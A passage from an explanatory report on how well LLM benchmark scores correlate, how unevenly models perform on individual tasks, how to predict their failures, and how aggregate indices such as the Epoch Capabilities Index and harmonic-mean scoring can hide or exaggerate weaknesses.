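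Between benchmarks, the first component accounted for 67.1% of the variance. The second accounted for 10.1% and separated the two kinds of setup perfectly. In the common setup alone, the first component's share was 73.7%. The team left out 731 items on which all 16 combinations had the same score, and between the remaining single items the first component's share was only 32.0%.

| Study | Models | What the scores measure | Share of the first component or factor (%) |
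|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90 |
| Krakauer, release date removed | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 77 |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 82 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75 |
| Shi and colleagues | 8, in two setups | 54 benchmarks | 67 |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | About 50 |
| Shi and colleagues | 8, in two setups | 5,896 single items | 32 |

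The methods differ, so small differences between rows mean little. The contrast between the two rows from Shi and colleagues is meaningful because both rows come from the same test runs.

Averaging explains much of this contrast. Suppose every item has a correlation of only 0.3 with every other item. In a large set of such items, the first component would account for about 30% of the variance. But if researchers divided the items into benchmarks of 100 each, the benchmark scores would correlate at 0.98, because averaging cancels out most of the variation specific to each item. A weak tendency for better models to solve any given item is enough to produce very strong agreement between benchmarks. The first component's actual share of the variance between benchmarks was well below 98%, so the benchmarks must also differ in ways that averaging doesn't cancel, such as how much the test setup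 matters.

The item-level figure is often more relevant to users, because they bring one problem at a time. A model's overall advantage over another is a much weaker guide to which will solve a particular problem than to which will score higher on the next benchmark. But some of the remaining 68% is chance, since three attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model can solve an item. Benchmark scores contain noise too. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard in *AI Cartography* and warn that it is often unclear whether a ranking reflects real differences in capability.

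Shi and colleagues also tested how well they could predict a benchmark score from scores on other benchmarks. They hid half the scores and estimated them with a version of BenchPress. The typical error was 6.3 points out of 100, compared with 11.7 for guessing each benchmark's average. The error was 0.4 points for a test of fixing bugs in short programs, but about 20 for a test of financial analysis and 22 for one of programming from research papers. Models differed on these last two tests in ways that were hard to predict from their other scores.

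The team concluded that only 12 of the 54 benchmarks add independent information, because each of the others has a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. Some of the 12 are probably less distinct than this suggests. The method starts with the benchmark that agrees least with the rest, and a very small or very easy test can disagree just because its scores are noisy. The first on the list has only five items, another has eight, and a third is a programming test that the best models have almost mastered. A low correlation can come from a separate ability or a poor measurement, and 16 combinations of eight models are too few to tell which.

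### ReLE's anisotropy index

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim against a general factor. In *ReLE*, they tested 304 models on a large Chinese-language benchmark with seven broad domains, such as finance and law, divided into 22 narrower dimensions. They report an "anisotropy index" of 0.74 and conclude that modern models are highly specialised rather than generally superior.

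Anisotropy here means unevenness, but the index doesn't measure how uneven any one model is. Its formula is:

anisotropy index = 1 − average correlation between dimensions

A value of 0.74 means that the 22 dimensions had an average correlation of 0.26 across models. For the invented models A, B and C, the index would be below 0.01, although each model's profile is uneven. The index would be high if models differed in their strengths or if the scores were noisy.

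An average correlation of 0.26 is far below Epoch's median of 0.73. If all the correlations were equal, that average would mean the first component explains about 29% of the variance, close to what Shi and colleagues found for single items. The difference from Epoch's figure is again partly due to how finely the researchers divided the scores.

The correlations between the seven broad domains appear to be much higher, judging by the paper's own figures. Among commercial models, the standard deviation is about 8 to 11 points for the domain scores and 7.6 for the overall average. If the average correlation between domains were 0.26, strengths and weaknesses would partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the overall average would be only about 5.6 points. To reach 7.6, the average correlation must be about 0.6. So even in these data, a commercial model that is good in one domain tends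 to be good in the others.

The correlations also depend on which models are included. Some were tuned for using tools, and these averaged 74.8 on the tool-use domain, compared with 62.4 for commercial general-purpose models. Fang, Li and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to format, since the tuned models had been trained on the exact tool-call format the test required. Such differences lower the correlation between tool use and other abilities, but they do not show that the general-purpose models are worse at choosing tools.

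The team's second argument is that a model's rank depends on how much weight each ability gets. Under three sets of weights, favouring general language, professional knowledge or reasoning, the average model moved by as much as 11.4 places, compared with about 5 on two older Chinese benchmarks. When the team repeated the analysis for 50 models using every item instead of a sample, the figure fell only to 10.8, so sampling noise is not the main cause. This is good evidence that models differ in their relative strengths. But 11.4 places is less than 4% of a list of 304, so the result is still compatible with a strong general factor.

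### One ability or many that improve together

A general factor is a summary of correlations, and several causes could produce it. Psychologists have argued about this since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical pattern, which is well established in people, from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that every test draws on many small abilities. Two tests that share some of these abilities will correlate, even if no single ability underlies all tests.

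Epoch AI asks a similar question about LLMs and describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each requires its own work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

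Epoch sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Epoch finds stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one improvement helped everywhere. This evidence is still inconclusive, since the specialised training might also improve other abilities.

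Experiments that change the training are better suited to this question than correlations. In *Where and What to Reward?*, training on mathematics alone also improved programming, which supports the deep world, at least for those two abilities. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, skill at arithmetic did not carry over to a setting almost absent from the original training, which fits the contingent world.

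A third possibility is that a larger model trained on more text gets better at many separate abilities at once, without any one of them causing the rest. The general factor would then be neither a single ability nor the result of separate work on each task. Kearns's finding that size explains part of the correlation between subtasks fits this explanation, as does Thomson's theory.

Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that developers could not have trained for, then checking whether the scores follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training data contained. Researchers also pay more attention to benchmarks on which leading models do badly, so a collection of unusual tests would probably exaggerate the exceptions.

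Two existing tests come close to this proposal. In *TASTE*, the general ability of some of the best models did not extend to judging research proposals. *EsoLang-Bench*, which tests models on unusual programming languages, gave a more mixed result. Strong general ability seems to have helped GPT-5.4 get around its lack of practice in them once it could run code, but the weaker Kimi K2.5 mostly failed to do so.

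In the deep world, tasks that developers neglect would improve along with everything else. In the contingent world, Epoch expects that developers would have to pay for each improvement, and that progress would stay broad only as long as growth and investment let them keep working on everything at once.

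## Unevenness at work and the prediction of failures

Correlations between benchmarks help people compare models, but someone who already uses a model at work needs to know whether it will get the next task right, because a wrong answer can be as well written as a right one.

### Consultants with GPT-4

The experiment behind the phrase "jagged frontier" took place in 2023 at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants, about 7% of the firm's consultants who do not manage others. Each consultant first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after training in writing prompts.

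About half of the consultants, 385, worked on a product idea for a shoe company. They had up to 18 tasks, such as proposing shoes for a neglected market, dividing customers into groups and drafting a press release. Three people graded each answer. The team had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could produce good answers for these tasks from simple prompts.

The other 373 consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given the instructions and all the material.

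| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: quality of answers (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe project: share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe project: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: rating for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brand case: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |

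On the shoe project, GPT-4 helped consultants work faster and better. Those who had done worst on the baseline task gained the most, though the stronger half also improved. On the brand case, the two groups with GPT-4 were right 19 percentage points less often, on average, than the group without it. Their recommendations still got higher ratings for coherence, so a manager judging by coherence would have preferred the less accurate work.

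The groups with GPT-4 also finished the brand case 7 to 12 minutes sooner, which suggests that many participants accepted its conclusion without working through the interviews. The group trained in prompting did worst, although the difference between it and the other GPT-4 group could be due to chance.

The experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because the team designed the brand case to make GPT-4 fail. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, recalls in One Useful Thing's *centaurs and cyborgs* that this "wasn't easy", since GPT-4 could do so much of what consultants do. The claim that the two assignments were about equally hard also rests on their designers' judgement, and nobody did both assignments.

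GPT-4 from April 2023 is now outdated, and a model from late 2026 may well identify what the interviews imply, but the finding about people is more durable. The consultants were working in their own field on a type of case that BCG uses in job interviews, with bonuses at stake, and many still missed the error. Mollick also describes an earlier experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found that recruiters given high-quality AI became careless and relied less on their own judgement. If that is typical, better models could make the remaining errors harder to catch.

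### AI research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November subtitled "The jagged frontier", gives much more recent figures on the company's own research staff, who hand much of their work to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often the agents finished a task without human intervention.

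| Task | Period in 2026 | Finished unaided (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March | 23 |
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | October | 46 |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March | 13 |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | October | 35 |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79 |
| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | 1 August to 18 October | 25 |

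The last two rows show how uneven the agents were within one organisation's work. Someone who had spent a month watching an agent monitor training runs would expect far too much of it on serving code. Part of the gap may come from differences in task length, but the report of these figures doesn't say how long either kind of task would take a person.

OpenAI estimated success on these tasks rather than grading them as an examiner would. An earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 6 September, describes the company's method at that time. The company used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts tasks into successes and failures, and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and omitted chart points that represented fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November report used an updated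 method, so some of these details may have changed.

Leaving out uncertain cases probably raises the success rate, because tasks without a clear outcome are often open-ended and models tend to do worse on open-ended tasks. Counting only unaided successes lowers the rate and makes agents look less useful than they are. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, and a researcher who steps in once during a day's work may still save most of the day.

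The biggest difficulty is that researchers choose what to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices about delegation could both explain the rise since March. Suppose an agent's success rate stays at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving tasks. If monitoring grew from one fifth of the delegated tasks to three fifths, with serving making up the rest, the overall success rate would still rise from 36% to 57%.

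The choice of tasks can also hide progress. OpenAI's September report found that researchers had begun handing over longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a person removes some of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty. The doubling from 23% to 46% is large enough that the agents very probably improved, but it doesn't measure how much.

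According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The figure weights tasks by how long they would take people. Because it is a share of the company's research work, it is less affected by which tasks people delegate, but it depends partly on Claude's own ratings.

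### What people expect a model to get right

Whether people delegate a task to a model depends on how well they expect it to perform, and they form that expectation partly by extrapolating from answers they have already seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people changed their expectations about one question after seeing what a model got right or wrong elsewhere. The questions came from 79 tasks in two large benchmarks.

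People extrapolated in consistent ways that a language-processing model could learn to predict, but their extrapolations did not match where LLMs succeed. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to use them for.

A stronger model can do more harm than a weaker one because people trust it with more questions. Suppose people ask a weak model only 10 questions, of which it gets 9 right (90%), and a strong model 60, of which it gets 51 right (85%). If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one point, the strong model is much more useful, with 42 points against 8. If a wrong answer loses ten points, the strong model ends up with −39 points and the weak one with −1.

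*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) tested whether users can rely on a model for easy questions. It compared older and newer models from three families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography. Questions that people find easy were generally easier for the models too, so human intuition about difficulty was of some use. But even with larger models trained to follow instructions, no level of difficulty was low enough for users to assume that the answer would be right.

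The same study found that early models often avoided a question or gave a clearly irrelevant answer, while later models more often gave a wrong answer that looked sensible. People checking the answers frequently overlooked these errors. A model that answers more questions can therefore get more of them right and still make more mistakes that go unnoticed.

These results are for models from 2024 and earlier, and current models make far fewer errors on easy questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got nearly 98% of the elementary problems in *Humanity's First Exam* right, but its few failures were persistent. Users can therefore rely on a model to answer an easy-looking question correctly much more than they could in 2024, but not completely.

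### Gans's model of hidden weak spots

The bridge example, in which users spend most of their time on the long spans, simplifies a theory that Gans published in January 2026. The full theory explains when people should use a model whose weak spots they can't see, and how valuable it would be to see them.

Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer changes randomly as one moves along the line, so knowing the answer to one task helps with its neighbours and helps less with distant tasks. The model knows the correct answer at randomly scattered points, with an average of *λ* points per unit of distance. Between two known points *a* and *b*, its best guess lies on the straight line that connects their answers. The expected squared error of that guess at a task *x* is:

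*σ*²(*x*) = (*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*)

The error is zero at the known points and largest in the middle of the gap, and its average over the gap is one sixth of the gap's length. With randomly scattered points, the average gap has length 1/*λ*. As on the bridge, longer gaps contain more tasks, so the gap containing a randomly chosen task has an average length of 2/*λ*. The average error users encounter is therefore 1/(3*λ*), twice the average error in a gap of length 1/*λ*.

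The user's payoff from relying on the model for a task is:

payoff = 1 − *σ*²(*x*) / *q*

Here *q* is the user's tolerance for error, which is higher when mistakes are less harmful or easier to catch. Not using the model has a payoff of zero. A user who can't see *σ*² has to use the model for everything or nothing, and using it is worthwhile only if *q* is at least 1/(3*λ*).

Suppose *q* is 0.25 and the model has one known point per unit of distance. Someone who judges by the average gap expects an error of 0.17 and a payoff of 0.33 per task. But users actually face an average error of 0.33, which lowers the payoff to −0.33, so a model with good average quality can disappoint in use.

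The table shows what happens as the model learns more, with *q* held at 0.25. The last column, calculated from Gans's formula, is the payoff for someone who can see how reliable the model is on each task and uses it only where that is worthwhile.

| Known points per unit | Average error | Payoff from using the model every time | Payoff from using it only where reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.26 |
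| 2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

In the first row, a user without this information should not use the model, while an informed user would benefit from relying on it for about half of the tasks. By the last row, the information has almost no value. The result depends on the stakes as well as the model, because only the product of *λ* and *q* matters. If the model becomes four times as dense in knowledge but users start giving it work where they can tolerate only a quarter as much error, the first row applies again.

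Most users cannot see how reliable a model is on each task, so they have to learn it from experience. Gans treats this as estimating a map of reliability from the tasks the user has already tried, and derives a limit on how fast the largest remaining uncertainty can shrink. Learning is slow if tasks differ in many ways or if reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. Real prompts differ in wording, subject, length and much else, so a few weeks of use may not be enough to learn where a model is reliable. Its reliability may also change when the developer releases a new version.

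The theory's claim that larger models stay just as jagged assumes that new knowledge lands at random. Developers can do better than random by finding the longest gaps and training on those. Gans discusses this possibility as "regularity", and it would reduce the excess error users meet even if the amount of knowledge stayed the same. The model also assumes that answers are numbers with larger or smaller errors, while the brand case had one right answer and several wrong ones.

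A further assumption is that users learn nothing from the answer itself. In practice, a programmer can run code and a translator can reread a sentence, which reveals some errors and raises *q* in Gans's terms. Such checks may explain why so many people find models useful in programming even where unaided success rates are low.

### Predicting success from what a question demands

Gans's informed user needs a signal of reliability for each task. The ADeLe Team tries to supply one. ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", was introduced in a 2026 Nature paper whose first author, Lexin Zhou, also led the 2024 study of errors on easy questions.

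The method starts with 18 capabilities that the team chose in advance, including attention, comprehension, logical reasoning and knowledge of various sciences. Each has a rubric, written with help from experts, that defines how much of that capability a question demands. The team rates a large set of questions with these rubrics and records which questions a model gets right. This shows how quickly the model's success rate falls as each demand rises, and the results for all 18 capabilities form its ability profile.

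To predict whether the model will solve a new question, the method rates the question's demands and compares them with the model's profile. Prunty and colleagues used a similar comparison to rank models for office work. ADeLe was tested on whether it could predict success on individual questions, using 15 models that included OpenAI models, Meta's Llama models and smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1.

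They report the accuracy of the predictions as AUROC, the chance that the method gave a higher probability of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Model | New questions from familiar tasks | Questions from unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.87 | 0.84 |
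| OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Here, a task is familiar if the method had already been given other questions from it. The drop on unfamiliar tasks is small, so a profile contains information that applies to new kinds of work. This is encouraging because people extrapolate so poorly in the same situation.

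A predictor with an AUROC of 0.85 still makes many mistakes. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and that the predicted difficulties of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. To catch 80 of the 100 errors, a user would have to check about 320 answers, 240 of which would be right. The error rate among the other 680 would be about 3% instead of 10%. The extra checking would be worthwhile for sorting customer emails, but a 3% error rate would be far too high for drug doses.

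AUROC also measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. A method could rank every question correctly and still greatly overestimate each chance of success, so a user who needs actual probabilities would have to check them separately.

The strongest of the 15 models is o1, from 2024, and the team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it released ADeLe in March 2025. Their failures may be harder to predict. A model that gets nearly everything right on a test provides few failures to learn from. Failures on *Humanity's First Exam* also often affected only one version of a problem, and rubrics for broad capabilities could easily give all the versions the same rating.

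One of the 18 ratings is "volume", the time a task would take a person. The team found that volume predicts success very well, which supports OpenAI's practice of grouping tasks by human working time. They also found that adding the other ratings improves predictions substantially. A manager who knows only that a task would take a person three hours is missing much of what determines whether an agent can do it.

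### Deciding what to hand over

Neither public benchmarks nor intuition can replace trying a model on one's own work. A benchmark's name is not a reliable indication of what it measures. When the ADeLe Team compared the capabilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to test with those they did test, the highest overlap was 40%, and nine benchmarks had none. These figures depend on the team's own rubrics, but they are so low that a high score on a reasoning benchmark, for example, is weak evidence of how well a model will do on a reasoning task at work.

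A trial of a model needs more tasks than most people would try. If a model makes no mistakes on 30 tasks, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 tasks without an error. The tasks should be a random sample of those that come up at work, because examples chosen by hand tend to be typical. Repeating each task several times also helps, since a model may solve it only on some attempts. The results are only a rough guide to how a new version of the model will perform.

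How much to check depends on the cost of an error. If a model is wrong 2% of the time and an undetected error costs $5,000, checking an answer saves up to $100 on average, so a check that costs $30 is worth doing. If an error costs $20, the same check costs more than it saves. A rule such as "always review the output" is too strict when errors cost little, and it may lead people to review carelessly when errors cost a lot.

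Giving a task to a model can be worthwhile even when the model will probably fail. Suppose a programming task would take a person three hours, and giving it to an agent and testing the result takes half an hour. If the agent has a 25% chance of success, the attempt takes 30 minutes and saves 45 on average, so it is worth making even if a failed attempt produces nothing useful. It would not be worth making if testing took an hour. OpenAI's researchers may therefore be acting sensibly when they give agents serving code that the researchers will usually have to finish themselves.

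That calculation depends on people noticing the failures. The consultants with the brand case often missed them because the recommendation was coherent and agreed with the spreadsheet, so rereading it would have revealed little. They needed to check it independently against the interviews, but the time for that check was part of the time GPT-4 seemed to save them. When an answer is hard to verify and an error would have serious consequences, it may be better for a person to reach a conclusion before seeing the model's.

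Similar-looking tasks need separate trials. The brand case included a persuasive writing task that GPT-4 could do well and an analysis that it got wrong. A firm that had tested only the writing, or only cases that could be solved from the spreadsheet alone, would have had no warning of the failure. It would have learned more from a few cases in which the sources conflict.

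## What a single aggregate score shows and hides

People often start with an aggregate score, a single number that combines results on many tasks or benchmarks, because testing models on their own work takes time. Two models with very different strengths can have the same score, and changing how the results are averaged can put either one ahead.

### How averaging rules trade strengths against weaknesses

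Suppose model A scores 60 on each of four tasks, while model B scores 90, 90, 55 and 5.

| Rule | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the scores and divide by 4 | 60 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the scores and take the fourth root | 60 | 39 |
| Harmonic mean | Divide 4 by the sum of 1/score | 60 | 17 |
| Lowest score | Ignore everything else | 60 | 5 |
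| Mean of the first two tasks | Add those two scores and divide by 2 | 60 | 90 |

Someone who needs only the first two tasks should choose B. For someone who does all four tasks, B also has the higher average if the fourth task makes up less than a quarter of the work and the other three share the rest equally.

The arithmetic mean suits separate jobs, where failing at one doesn't spoil another. The geometric mean suits steps in a single job. If the scores are independent chances of success, A gets through all four steps 13% of the time and B only 2%. Ranking models by geometric mean always gives the same order as ranking them by this chance. The harmonic mean suits speeds. Someone who reads four equally long documents at 90, 90, 55 and 5 pages an hour averages 17 pages an hour, because they spend most of the time on the last one.

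The rules differ in how much a gain on a strong task counts relative to a gain on a weak one. Adding 10 points to either B's worst task or one of its best raises its arithmetic mean by 2.5. The harmonic mean would rise from 17 to 37 in the first case and by less than 0.1 in the second.

Weights have a similar effect, even when nobody chose them deliberately. The 2023 ChatGPT average, for example, counted four versions of one emotion experiment as four tasks. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, cite a model that scored 54% overall on a mathematics benchmark but between 27% and 74% on individual topics. They also used patterns inside a small Llama model to estimate which concepts ten common benchmarks cover. Most concepts got little coverage, while a few, including discussions of English football, got a great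 deal. The concept labels are rough because software assigned them, but an average over questions clearly gives the most weight to the topics with the most questions.

### A measure that penalises imbalance

Hendrycks and colleagues used the arithmetic mean for their ten domain scores, so full marks in mathematics can make up for having no long-term memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a general intelligence needs adequate ability in every domain. The paper uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*. For *n* domain scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, each between 0 and 1, the average is:

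*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. The coherence score is the average of *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

| | Arithmetic mean (%) | Geometric mean (%) | Harmonic mean (%) | Coherence score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
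| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

Fourati puts GPT-5's arithmetic mean at 58%, although the domain scores in Hendrycks and colleagues' table add up to 57.

A single zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one in a million. Replacing them with 1% instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to about 39% and its coherence score to about 36%. A short memory test can't distinguish an ability of one in a million from one of 1%, so the 24% is much less exact than it looks.

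The measure also gives some rankings that few users would agree with. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would score about 38%, slightly less than a system that scored 40% in every domain.

Fourati argues that fixing one critical weakness can greatly improve a whole system, and illustrates this by raising GPT-5's score for storing memories from 0 to 30%. That change adds 3 points to the arithmetic mean and lifts the coherence score to roughly 54%. But the formula guarantees such a jump, so the jump isn't evidence that real systems work this way. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics without any long-term memory, so its worst weakness did not limit all its other abilities.

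The paper also notes that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, between 10% and 18%, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because the percentages come from unrelated scales. The coherence score is still a useful warning that a total of 58% can include a complete failure, but the list of ten scores shows this too and also identifies the failure.

### When one task dominates the score

A scoring rule that penalises weakness can also let a few failures outweigh all the other results. SWE-fficiency is a benchmark of 498 tasks in which a coding agent tries to make real software run faster. The score on each task is the agent's speed-up divided by an expert's, so a score of 1 means the agent matched the expert. The benchmark combines these scores with a harmonic mean and treats any score below 0.001 as 0.001.

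In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each task contributes to a harmonic mean. A task with score *s* adds 1/*s* to the sum in the denominator, so matching the expert's speed-up adds 1 and doubling it adds 0.5. A score of 0.001 adds 1,000, which is more than all the other tasks combined would add if the agent matched the expert on each of them.

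The submission that used Claude Opus 4.5 had an overall score of 0.225, but its median task score was 0.986, so it nearly matched the expert on a typical task. One task, with a score of 0.00134, carried 33.6% of the weight. Leaving it out would raise the overall score to about 0.34.

The ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in each of the eight submissions that Chen and colleagues examined. When they raised the minimum to 0.5, so that no task could count more than twice as much as an expert-level result, six of the eight submissions changed rank. Opus 4.5 fell from first to third, and GPT-5 from second to fifth.

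Chen and colleagues acknowledge that heavy penalties can be reasonable. Someone who has to run all the programs would spend much of the total time waiting for the slowest. But a task can score close to zero simply because the expert made a program hundreds of times faster and the agent did not. A submission's rank can then depend mostly on the few tasks that allow such large speedups.

A related benchmark, GSO, avoids this by scoring agents by the share of tasks on which they at least match the expert. GPT-5 ranked seventh of the eight submissions. GSO's rule has the opposite fault, since an agent that achieves 95% of the expert's speed-up on a task gets the same credit as one that achieves none.

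### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks become too easy within months or years, so an old model and a new one may have few tests in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it uses scores from 41 benchmarks. If one model has taken tests 1 and 2 and another has taken tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 connect tests 1 and 3.

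The method comes from educational testing, where students often sit different exams. It gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4.

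| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark results, without using release dates or model size. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes are weak evidence of a model's ability. Every other model gets a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing its true value if the method's assumptions hold.

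The main weakness of the ECI is its assumption that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, accept that this assumption is false and ask whether it is still useful. Their version accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. It underestimated the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a programming benchmark and of several Gemini models on a benchmark that uses images, so two models with the same ECI can have different strengths.

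Like correlations, the ECI hides weaknesses that all models share, because a benchmark on which every model does badly gets a higher estimated difficulty. The index therefore works well for comparing models with each other but poorly for finding where they fall short of people.

Epoch AI adds that a single ECI value means nothing without another to compare it with. A highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very good in its field. A model's value can change when new data arrive, even if the model has no new results, and developers can inflate it by tuning the model to popular benchmarks. Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected for a model with a general ECI of 160.

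### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The company Artificial Analysis takes the simpler approach of running a fixed set of tests on current models and publishing a weighted arithmetic mean of the results. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the weights for version 5.0.

| Category | Test | Questions or tasks | Weight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 91 | 15 |
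| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 657 | 5 |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf (long documents) | 100 | 5 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 15 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 15 |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 10 |
| General | AA-Omniscience (facts) | 3,000 | 15 |
| General | HLE-Diamond (hard questions) | 1,000 | 10 |

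Each category counts for a quarter of the total, so 10 extra points in coding cancel out 10 fewer in science. Some individual tests are much stricter. On FrontierCode, a solution that fails one essential check scores zero for the whole task, however good the rest of the code is.

The number of questions in each test also matters. One CritPt question is worth 0.25% of the index, 50 times as much as one AA-Omniscience question. Artificial Analysis runs each CritPt question five times, which reduces the effect of luck in a model's answers but not the effect of which questions were chosen. If a model scored about 50% on every test, the choice of questions alone could give its total a margin of error of up to about three points. Some of this error cancels when two models answer the same questions, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that one model is better.

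The index covers mainly English text. Artificial Analysis tests images, speech and other languages separately, so a model's mistakes with images barely affect its index score.

Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis benchmark aren't comparable. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark...* reports that the top score was 73 in the version before 4.0 and 50 in version 4.0, because the tests had changed. Claude Fable 5 led version 4.1 with 60, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but the increase from 50 to 60 reflects both better models and different tests. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a set of PhD-level science questions that had become too easy and gave more weight to private tests, which developers can't train for directly.

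The index is most useful for comparing current models on a mix of work like the one in the table. The ECI is better for comparing models across several years, and it can include models that have not been run on every test.

### What voting theory rules out

Some leaderboards combine rankings instead of scores, treating each test as a voter. This avoids deciding whether 10 points on one test are worth 10 on another, but the majority results can contradict each other. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen et al., 2026) gives an example from the formal logic questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

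| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time taken | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length of answer (shorter is better) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. No ranking of the three models agrees with all three of these comparisons.

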